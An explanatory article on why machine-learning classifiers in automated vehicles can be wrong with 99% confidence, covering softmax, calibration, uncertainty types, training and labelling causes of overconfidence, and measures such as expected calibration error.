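# High-Confidence Errors of Machine-Learning Classifiers in Automated Driving

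## What does it mean when a classifier is 99% confident?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Automated vehicles use classifiers to sort the objects around them into classes such as vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Along with the class, the program usually outputs its confidence: the probability it assigns to the class it has chosen for that one input. A high confidence can accompany a wrong class. Suppose a person pushes a bicycle across a road at night and the car's classifier outputs "vehicle, 99%". The rest of the car's software now has a precise-looking number for a vehicle that does not exist, and no sign that anything is amiss. (An Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The 99% belongs to the example, not to that crash.)

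### How the percentage comes about

Engineers use supervised learning, rather than hand-written rules, to make a classifier recognise pedestrians. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes the process as follows. Engineers collect a large set of training images and label each with the correct answer, such as "pedestrian". An algorithm then adjusts the millions or billions of numerical parameters in a neural network to reduce a loss function, which measures the network's errors on those images. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero loss would not guarantee correct answers on new images. When the network later processes a new image in the car, its score depends only on that image and the fitted parameters.

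The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With logits of 6, 1 and 0 the total is about 407.1, and the calculation runs like this:

| Class | Logit | *e* to that power | Share of total |
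|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 6 | 403.4 | 99.1% |
| Cyclist | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

The confidence is the largest percentage. The exponential step greatly enlarges the differences between logits, so a lead of five points becomes a ratio of about 148 to 1 between the percentages. Only these differences affect the result. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives 2, −3 and −4 and leaves the percentages exactly the same, although every class now has a lower raw score. If the overall level of the logits held any hint that none of the classes fits well, softmax removes it.

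### What the percentage leaves out

The 99.1% therefore only compares the listed classes with one another. It does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) attributes this to softmax's closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. The paper calls an input novel if the chance of drawing such an input as a training example is close to zero. These inputs are more commonly called out-of-distribution.

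*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a picture of a cactus. It must still output cat or dog, because the two probabilities have to sum to one. The same constraint can also make a classifier look undecided. A picture with both a cat and a dog in it may come out at 50% each, even if the network has picked up strong features of both animals.

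*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the car-parts supplier Bosch, points out that many detection datasets contain no electric scooter riders, so a network would generally class them as pedestrians. The paper concludes that softmax values cannot count as probabilities of being right, because the network has a fixed list of classes and can meet objects on the road that are not on it.

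The score can still reflect that an input is unfamiliar. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the contrary impression comes largely from toy examples with two or three input dimensions. In a deep network, the confidence depends on how strongly the image shows the features that distinguished the training classes, and on how familiar the combination of those features is. An image with few such features tends to get a lower score. But an image of a person with a bicycle shows familiar features, such as wheels, a metal frame and perhaps a reflector, and the formula doesn't guarantee a lower score when their arrangement is odd.

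The score also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. Abrecht and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, doesn't account for some mistakes, such as classifying a person as road, being far more dangerous than others, such as classifying a bus as a truck.

### Calibration

For the 99% to mean what it appears to mean, the classifier has to be calibrated, which is to say that its confidence agrees with the frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal definition. For every value *p* between 0 and 1,

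P(output is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 outputs with 80% confidence should be correct, and 99 of every 100 with 99% confidence. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its outputs that are correct. Guo and colleagues observe that no practical classifier is perfectly calibrated. Testers also cannot check calibration exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set will contain hardly any outputs at precisely 99%. They therefore group outputs into intervals, such as 98% to 100%, and compare the average confidence in each interval with the share of correct outputs.

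Calibration describes a group of outputs and is no guarantee about any particular one. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 images a confidence of 99% and gets 100 of them wrong. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. But if 50 of the 10,000 images show a person pushing a bicycle, all 50 can be among the errors without changing the calibration.

Calibration also depends on which group of cases it is measured on. A classifier that is calibrated on dry daytime streets may not be calibrated in sleet. The National Academies therefore ask for calibration under the conditions the system meets after deployment, which engineers know least about beforehand.

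### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a classifier's answer. One of them, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) had a network assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, and found higher aleatoric uncertainty along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. For example, a distant figure that covers a dozen pixels may lack the detail needed to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist.

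Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. *Determining uncertainty, part 1*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a model that fails to identify a person in a costume or an unusual pose as human. This can happen even when the picture is sharp, because the training data lacks people who look like that.

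Softmax scores reflect ambiguity in the training data better than they reflect gaps in it. If the training set contains many blurred figures, some labelled "pedestrian" and some "cyclist", training pushes the network towards splitting the percentage between the two. But if the set contains no one in a costume, no example pushes the score for costumes in any direction. Kendall and Gal write that normalised scores do not necessarily capture model uncertainty, and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the data. According to Abrecht and colleagues, a single network can learn to output its aleatoric uncertainty, but estimating epistemic uncertainty requires an additional source of knowledge.

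The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that engineers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, though it is called irreducible, by measuring something extra. For example, a distance sensor might resolve what is ambiguous from the dozen pixels alone. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for using two terms to cover many more than two concepts.

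*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) adds the refinement that matters most for driving. It proves that some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink however much data of the same kind one adds. Young's construction has two regions, A and B. All training examples come from A, where the labels are coin flips, while in B a single hidden bit fixes the label. A billion examples from A reveal nothing about the hidden bit, but in the noise-free version one example from B reveals it completely. If a small fraction η of the data does come from B, *n* examples barely reduce the uncertainty until *n* is of the order of 1/η. The proof does not cover driving, but by analogy, if one frame in ten million shows a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, a million frames of ordinary driving will hardly help, and someone has to film that scene specifically.

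### From the camera to the brakes

The effect of a classifier's error depends on the later stages of the driving system. Cameras, often together with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), supply raw data. The perception stage turns the data into a list of objects with classes, positions and speeds. This stage includes the classifier and software that merges the sensor data and tracks each object from frame to frame. The planner uses the object list, not the images, to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A wrong class therefore reaches the planner unless another component catches it.

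Several proposals use a classifier's confidence to catch its errors. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car whose detection network is not confident about an obstruction should rely more on its other sensors for braking. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) slows the car when the classifier is uncertain and otherwise keeps its speed. These safeguards respond to low confidence, so the dangerous case for them is a high-confidence error, a wrong output whose confidence is above the level at which the system acts on it without further checks.

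### The argument against relying on the score

With these pieces in place, the case against acting on a confidence score by itself takes five steps:

1. The classifier computes its score from what training extracted from the training data.
2. Those data cover only part of the world and describe it imprecisely.
3. So the score can be high where the answer is wrong.
4. The vehicle acts on the score.
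5. So the score alone cannot justify an action.

Much of this is in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), an earlier Bosch paper that lists nine safety concerns about neural networks in vehicle perception. The first is that the development data may approximate the real world badly, because of bias, factors that nobody thought to record, or a slightly different camera angle in another model of car. Another is that people mostly label the data by hand, and their errors pass into both the network and its test results. A separate concern is "unreliable confidence information". Ideally, Willers and colleagues write, the network would indicate whether its prediction can be trusted, and the car could then give more weight to a parallel sensor, hand over to the driver or start an emergency manoeuvre. They warn that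 using the highest class probability for this purpose may be "highly critical" if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

In safety engineering, each component of a conventional system has a written specification. The National Academies' summary treats the training examples as the specification of a learned component. The committee holds that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. It adds that coverage is hard to define for camera images, because every image is far from every other in terms of raw pixels, and that existing methods have difficulty deciding whether a new input is covered. The origin of the data makes the problem worse. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said at a webinar covered by Frueh (2025) in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that training data often accumulate as a side effect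 of ordinary business, away from the setting in which the technology will operate.

The weakest step in the argument is the third, from partial data to high scores. Gaps in the data make errors likely, but they do not by themselves make the errors confident. If a classifier's score fell steadily as inputs moved away from the training set, this step would mostly fail. The argument therefore also needs evidence about how networks behave. Willers and colleagues cite results that standard training tends to produce overconfident networks, some of which can give arbitrarily high probabilities far from the training data.

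Every instrument is sometimes wrong, and only measurement can show how often a classifier is wrong when its confidence is high. The conclusion here is only that a high confidence score is not enough on its own. Willers and colleagues call confidence information a "vital enabler" of a safety argument, and the National Academies want components whose low uncertainty would guarantee high accuracy. Both want a better score, used with other safeguards.

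The argument can also be read in two ways, which call for different remedies. If the classifier is calibrated, a 99% output is by definition wrong once in 100 times. That makes about 10 errors in 1,000 such outputs, and recalibration can't remove them because the score already matches the error rate. The question is then whether one error in 100 is tolerable, when a common target for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. If the classifier is instead overconfident, a 99% output is wrong more than 1% of the time. If only 95% of those outputs are right, 1,000 of them contain 50 errors, and the planner is working with an error rate five times the stated one.

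Which reading applies varies between networks. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that some of the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Neural networks therefore need not be overconfident, and a good part of their overconfidence must come from how people design and train them.

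## How does training produce a wrong answer with 99% confidence?

The formula that training minimises can make a classifier overconfident even when the data is good. The data can also cause overconfidence if it has too few examples of some kind of object, classes in the wrong proportions, wrong labels, or backgrounds that reveal the class. The arithmetic of a common type of network also raises confidence on inputs very far from the training data. Several of these causes can affect the same image.

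### The loss falls as confidence rises

For one training image, cross-entropy (the usual loss function) is

loss = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class and ln is the natural logarithm. Training lowers the average of this loss over all training images. The loss gets smaller and smaller as *p* rises, but never reaches zero:

| Probability of the labelled class | Loss |
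|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 |

If "vehicle" were the correct label in the earlier example, the logits 6, 1 and 0 would already give the right answer, with a probability of 99.1% and a loss of 0.009. Only more confidence could lower the loss further. Doubling the logits to 12, 2 and 0 would leave the answer unchanged but raise the probability to 99.995% and cut the loss to 0.00005.

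*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) splits the list of logits into a direction, which determines the winning class, and an overall size. Increasing the size reduces the loss on every training image that the network already classifies correctly. A probability of exactly 100% would require an infinite logit, so, as *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) points out, cross-entropy keeps pushing the probabilities towards certainty even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

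*No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that the winning logit's lead can keep growing after the network classifies every training image correctly, but that this alone does not imply worse calibration. Rising confidence is a problem only when it exceeds the network's accuracy on new images.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. If the network assigns 99% to a wrong class, at most 1% remains for the labelled class and the loss is at least 4.6. At 99.99%, it is at least 9.2. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected loss over all possible inputs is lowest exactly when the network outputs the true probabilities. But training uses a finite set of images, and a large network can learn to classify all of them correctly. High confidence then no longer raises the loss on any training image. The network still misclassifies some new images, and it computes their scores from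 logits enlarged in the same way.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One was LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, and the other was a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

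They also tracked a 110-layer ResNet during training. After 250 passes through the data, they reduced the size of the training steps tenfold, and both the error rate and the loss on test images immediately dropped. The test loss then rose for the rest of training, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who chooses the version with the fewest errors therefore gets worse probabilities than an earlier version would have given.

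A network can make fewer errors and still have a higher loss because the loss is logarithmic. If one wrong output goes from 99% to 99.99% confidence, its loss rises by 4.6. That cancels the reduction in loss from about 460 correct outputs going from 99% to nearly 100%.

Guo and colleagues found worse calibration in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network), or were trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They did not claim that any of these causes overconfidence. The question is still not fully settled. *h-calibration* (2025) describes the link with overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) as something researchers have hypothesised or observed.

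*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a plausible reason why some image classifiers are severely overconfident and others are well calibrated. Engineers stop training language models before the loss on held-out data rises, but they judge classifiers by the number of errors and often keep training while that loss gets worse. This explanation fits the ResNet's training curve, and it would mean that overconfidence depends partly on when engineers stop training.

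*Socrates Loss* (2026) notes that newer networks, depending on their architecture, may be overconfident, underconfident, or overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. But training can still produce overconfidence. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), a training algorithm called Muon gave the winning logit an unusually large lead over the others. The network's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly on the training images, but it was severely overconfident on test images.

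### Too few examples, or none

Even a network whose training stopped at the right moment learns only from its training set. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's functional-safety standard, that even a representative set may contain few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare on the road.

Suppose a training set contains ten night-time images of a person very close to a bicycle, all labelled "cyclist" because the person is riding. On the road, some images that look like this will show a person pushing the bicycle. If the classifier gives "cyclist" a score of *p* on each of *n* such training images, the total loss is −*n* ln(*p*), which is lowest at *p* = 100% whether *n* is 10 or 100. Training pushes the score towards 100% in both cases, although 100 images are much better evidence than ten.

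If a share *q* of such images are exceptions, the chance that *n* independently chosen images contain none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Images, all of one class | Score with the lowest loss | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 3% |
| 299 | 100% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

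Even if ten similar images all show cyclists, the label "cyclist" could still be wrong for one such image in four. It takes about 300 images without an exception to support a claim that the label is right 99% of the time. The images must also be independent. Frames from the same video are not, so a hundred frames of the same cyclist may provide little more evidence than one. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2024) notes that in one synthetic driving dataset, all images from a scene are highly correlated.

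Real networks use the same features for many kinds of image rather than treating ten images as a separate category, and training ends before any score reaches 100%. A rare kind of image may therefore get a somewhat lower score than a common one. But the formula doesn't tie the reduction to the number of examples, and the planner doesn't receive that number along with the score.

The extreme case is an object from a class with no training examples, which the network must still assign to one of the classes it was trained on. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on handwritten letters. Its average confidence was 99% on digits and 82% on letters. Some high scores are to be expected because some letters look like digits, such as O and zero, but a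 confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 37% of the letters.

### The wrong proportions

A training set can have plenty of examples of every class and still produce a misleading 99%, if the classes are more or less common in it than on the road. Imagine a classifier that sorts debris on the road into plastic bags, which a car can drive over, and hard debris, which it should avoid. Suppose that 99% of bags look pale and crumpled, and that 1% of hard debris does too, perhaps because it is wrapped in something. The engineers collected equal numbers of both, but on the road only one such object in 1,000 is a bag. For 100,000 objects in each setting, these invented figures give:

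| | Training set | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bags | 50,000 | 100 |
| Hard debris | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Pale, crumpled bags | 49,500 | 99 |
| Pale, crumpled hard debris | 500 | 999 |
| Bags as a share of all pale, crumpled objects | 99% | 9% |

The classifier outputs "plastic bag, 99%" for every pale, crumpled object. This score is correct for the training set, where 99% of such objects are plastic bags. On the road only 9% are, so a car that drives over these objects because of the score hits something hard ten times out of eleven.

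Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem. If the engineers set aside part of the same collection as test data, bags and hard debris are equally common there too, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the test data.

Anyone who knows the proportions of bags and hard debris on the road can easily correct the score. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a bag. Multiplying these by the true ratio of bags to hard debris, 1 to 999, gives odds of about 0.1 to 1, or 9%. This works only if bags and hard debris each look the same on the road as in the training data. A greater difficulty is that the proportions differ between a motorway and a shopping street, and hardly anyone counts debris.

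Engineers have good reason to change the proportions, since a set collected by ordinary driving might contain almost no bags. Leaving the proportions alone can cause the opposite error on an unusual road. For example, a network trained almost entirely on motorway images, where pedestrians are very rare, will tend to give pedestrians scores that are too low in a town centre.

### Wrong labels

Labelling errors can raise or lower a network's confidence, depending on their pattern. Random errors make the network underconfident. Suppose annotators randomly mislabel one in ten clear pictures of pedestrians as "cyclist". The average loss over all the clear pictures is −0.9 ln(*p*) − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to "pedestrian". This loss is lowest at *p* = 90%, so the network's confidence settles at about 90% on pictures where it could be practically certain.

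Suppose that the annotators label everyone with a bicycle "cyclist", including people who are pushing one. For pictures of people pushing bicycles, the loss is then lowest when the network assigns "cyclist" a probability of 100%, so the network learns to give this wrong answer as confidently as a right one. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the wrong answer matches the test label and counts as correct.

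*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a text classifier became underconfident when some of its training labels were deliberately corrupted at random. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10% of the labels wrong, it was 4.6 points below, and with 40% wrong, 24.3 points below. Each level was run only once, and part of the drop may come from a later step that adjusted the scores using labels from the same corrupted file.

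One run in that study changed 20% of the labels to an easily confused class instead of a random one, and confidence again ended up 7.2 points below accuracy. So a tendency to confuse two classes isn't enough to produce confident errors, since most labels in each class are still right. The danger comes when a recognisable group of images gets the same wrong label nearly every time. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes label errors that depend on the image as more realistic than random ones, but much less studied because they are hard to model.

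Deep networks can memorise random label errors, so these errors do not keep confidence low for ever. In *ProSelfLC* (2022), image networks trained on CIFAR-100 with random wrong labels at first had confidence far below their accuracy. The gap was widest at around 21,000 training steps, when the networks began to fit the wrong labels.

Driving datasets contain many labelling errors, but most are not wrong classes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel KITTI and Cityscapes, two widely used collections of street scenes. At least 11 annotators judged the class of each object. The table gives the errors as percentages of the original number of labels. The "clear objects" columns include only errors involving objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on.

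| Error in the original labels | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not labelled | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% includes objects that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled, in regions they marked "don't care". *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of missing and inaccurate labels for KITTI's pedestrians at 18% or more.

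Wrong classes are rare in the labels, but a 99% score allows only one error in 100. In the 2026 study, experts checked random samples and found a wrong class in about 3.4% of KITTI's original labels and 2.4% of Cityscapes' original labels, each give or take about two percentage points. The relabelled versions did not have a lower rate of wrong classes. Labels that may be wrong more than 1% of the time can't be used to confirm that a classifier is right 99% of the time.

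Missing labels are more common and mostly affect small, partly hidden or crowded objects. A detector is normally trained to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background, including any pedestrians left unlabelled. Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 against those labels, but only about 27 against the corrected ones. Three general-purpose detectors that were not trained on KITTI's labels scored higher against the corrected labels than the original ones, with gains ranging from slight to clear. The best detector's score rose from 29 to 39. These results suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had learned to miss the kinds of objects its labels omit, although the scores measure detection rather than confidence.

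Even a label that most people would accept can hide uncertainty. If seven of 11 annotators see a pedestrian and four see a cyclist, an ordinary dataset records only "pedestrian", and training pushes the classifier's score for that label towards 100%.

### Backgrounds that stand in for the object

Correct labels can also lead to confident errors if something other than the object predicts them equally well. Suppose every person near a bicycle in the training set is riding it along a lane. The lane then predicts "cyclist" as reliably as the rider's posture does, and training can lower the loss by raising the weight of either. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) note in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that backgrounds often fill most of an image and tend to have simple features. Son and colleagues similarly argue that a network learns "road", which is plain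 and always looks similar, sooner than the more complicated shape of a car.

Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 (5%) show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. With standard training on all the images, the network classified 74.9% correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Removing those 240 images from training lowered this to 33.4%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

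*Noise or Signal* (2020) showed that suitably chosen backgrounds could make standard image classifiers label 87.5% of images with the background's class. It also found that more accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds, so the figure probably overstates the problem for the best current networks.

Street scenes show the same dependence. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) digitally removed objects from the test images of a network that assigns each pixel to a class. Removing a car noticeably changed how well the network marked the road in 21% of images, and the sidewalk in 22%. On unedited photographs, its score for sidewalks (the overlap between marked and true area, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67 with cars in the picture and 0.40 without. Streets without cars may also be harder for other reasons, but the editing experiment suggests that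 the missing cars contribute to the lower score. Retraining the network on images with objects removed reduced the shares of affected images to 9% for roads and 14% for sidewalks.

Son and colleagues did the reverse and masked the road under the cars. In their example from a driving simulator, the detector found three of four vehicles before the masking and only one after it. Normal traffic scenes don't have blank patches under cars, so this is better evidence of what the detector relies on than of how often it would fail.

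Most of these studies measure accuracy, but Shetty and colleagues also looked at a classifier's scores. For each object in a photograph, they made one copy with that object removed and several others, each with a different object removed. A sound classifier should give the object its lowest score in the copy that lacks it. In 34% of cases, at least one copy that still contained the object scored lower. For computer mice, the figure was over 90%. The score for "mouse" evidently depended largely on the things usually found around a mouse. When such things appear without the object, they can raise the score for the wrong class just as they would for the right one.

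### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that in networks built with ReLU, confidence must eventually rise towards 100% as the input moves away from the training data. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and many image classifiers use it between their layers. The proof does not cover networks based on attention layers, such as transformers.

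The network receives an image as a list of numbers, *x*. Each ReLU unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, each logit is a linear formula, a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore split into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formulas.

Now multiply every number in *x* by a factor α and let α grow. The input moves outwards in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line cannot keep crossing from one to another for ever. Beyond some point it stays in a single region, and there the logit of class *k* is

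α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ,

where *v*ₖ holds that region's weights for the class and *a*ₖ is its constant. The gap between the logits of two classes is then α times a fixed number, plus a constant, so it grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%, and a gap of 10, roughly twice as far out, gives 99.995%. The confidence approaches 100% as α increases.

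The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region, which would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the logits by a constant, only moves the point where the network reaches the same confidence further out. The result comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

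They acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image cannot move outwards without limit. To test whether confidence is too high within those limits, they trained networks on four image collections and measured average confidence on ordinary test images, images from unrelated collections, and blurred noise made from random or shuffled pixels.

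| Training images | Ordinary test images | Other collections | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 49–82% | 46% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72–73% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 95% | 74–80% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75% | 53–59% | 61% |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as a sensible score should, but it fell much too little. Every answer on the unrelated photographs was wrong, and a network that rated all ten classes equally likely would have output 10%. The CIFAR-10 network gave noise higher confidence than photographs of classrooms. A threshold that accepted 95% of its ordinary test images also accepted 78% of the house-number images. Average confidence doesn't show how many of the wrong answers reached 99%.

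Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem's construction by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, the typical factor was about eight, which gives brightness values that no camera could produce. They then forced the values back into the valid range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. Meaningless but valid images that get high confidence are therefore easy to find deliberately, although a car's camera is unlikely to produce them.

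One remedy is to retrain the network with noise. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and an extra term in the loss grows with the network's highest confidence on them. This pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on these images. In a stronger version, the training program first searches for slight changes to each noise image that raise the network's confidence the most, then trains on the altered image.

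With the stronger version, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the ideal value, and its test error fell slightly. On house numbers, its confidence fell from 80% to 26%. But it stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images much more, and went from 74% to 75% on classrooms. The theorem still applies to the retrained network, which reaches 99.9% confidence at a larger scaling factor. For driving, the results on photographs matter more than those on noise, because a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road looks far more like an ordinary street scene than like random pixels. Training on noise would probably do little to lower a network's confidence on that picture.

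## How often are high-confidence outputs wrong?

The share of wrong answers among outputs with 99% confidence depends heavily on the network, the images and how testers count errors. Current image classifiers are fairly well calibrated on photographs that resemble their training images. Detectors for driving have a more mixed record, and the usual measure of their calibration leaves out every object they fail to detect.

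### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Testers usually show a classifier's calibration in a reliability diagram. For each interval of confidence, called a bin, they plot the share of correct outputs against the average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

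ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of outputs in bin *i*, *N* is the total number of outputs, and the last factor is the gap between the bin's share of correct outputs and its average confidence. Bins with more outputs therefore count for more. Here is the calculation for 10,000 invented outputs:

| Confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
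|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 500 | 40% | 42% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 50–90% | 1,500 | 75% | 74% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 90–98% | 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 98–100% | 6,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 1.5 | 0.90 |

The ECE is 1.15 percentage points, which would be an excellent result for a real network. But the outputs in the top bin have an average confidence of 99.5%, so 30 of the 6,000 should be wrong, and 120 are. A planner that relies on these outputs encounters four times as many errors as you would expect from their confidence scores. Near 100% confidence, a gap of one or two points is large compared with the error rate, but ECE measures only the size of the gap.

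An overconfident classifier and an underconfident one can also have the same ECE, because ECE measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Nor does it measure how well a classifier distinguishes easy images from hard ones. If 80% of the objects on a road are vehicles, a program that labels every object a vehicle with 80% confidence has an ECE of zero.

ECE also depends on the number of bins. Minderer and colleagues explain that wide bins make it too low, because overconfident and underconfident outputs in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins make it too high, because each contains so few outputs that chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier has 100 outputs at 99% confidence, the share that are correct will differ from 99% by about 0.7 points on average. In one of their comparisons, changing the number of bins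 reversed the conclusion about whether more accurate networks were better or worse calibrated.

### Counting the confident errors

A vehicle that acts on scores above a threshold needs to know how many errors pass that threshold. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, describe two measures of this. For a chosen threshold,

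- the remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong with a confidence at or above the threshold;
- the remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs that it gets right with a confidence at or above the threshold.

If the vehicle has a safe fallback, such as slowing down, for every output below the confidence threshold, the remaining error rate indicates how often it acts on a wrong answer, and the remaining accuracy rate indicates how often it can drive normally. Engineers need both measures because a classifier whose confidence never reaches the threshold has a remaining error rate of zero, but the vehicle always uses its fallback.

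With a threshold of 98%, the classifier in the table has a remaining error rate of 1.2% (120 of 10,000) and a remaining accuracy rate of 58.8%. The other 40% of its outputs trigger the fallback. Both rates are shares of all inputs, so the error rate among the outputs the car acts on is higher, at 2% (120 of 6,000).

Bloomfield and colleagues cite an experiment on photographs of German traffic signs in which some methods had a remaining error rate below 0.1% and a remaining accuracy rate above 80%. Out of 1,000 signs, that means less than one confident error, more than 800 confident correct answers, and fewer than 200 signs that need the fallback. Bloomfield and colleagues consider these results promising but not yet safe or effective enough, and the dataset was limited.

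The two best methods in that experiment were a network trained to output its own confidence and a combination of several networks. The single network usually gave lower confidence scores, but a threshold of about 0.7 separated its right and wrong answers about as well as a threshold of 0.9 did for the combined networks. A classifier with badly calibrated scores can therefore still be useful if its wrong answers score lower than its right ones. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues advise against writing a fixed confidence threshold into a safety requirement. They recommend that the requirement limit the two rates instead, and that engineers find a suitable threshold again after each retraining.

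Minderer and colleagues also compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower, in a system that could reject low-confidence outputs for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty as long as the system rejected no more than 70% of outputs. The comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not on a road, but it shows that the network with the lowest ECE isn't necessarily the best one to put in a car.

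### Photographs like the training images

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 networks from 16 families on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which lack the convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) of earlier networks, were among the best. Many researchers had expected each more accurate generation to be worse calibrated, because Guo and colleagues had found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident.

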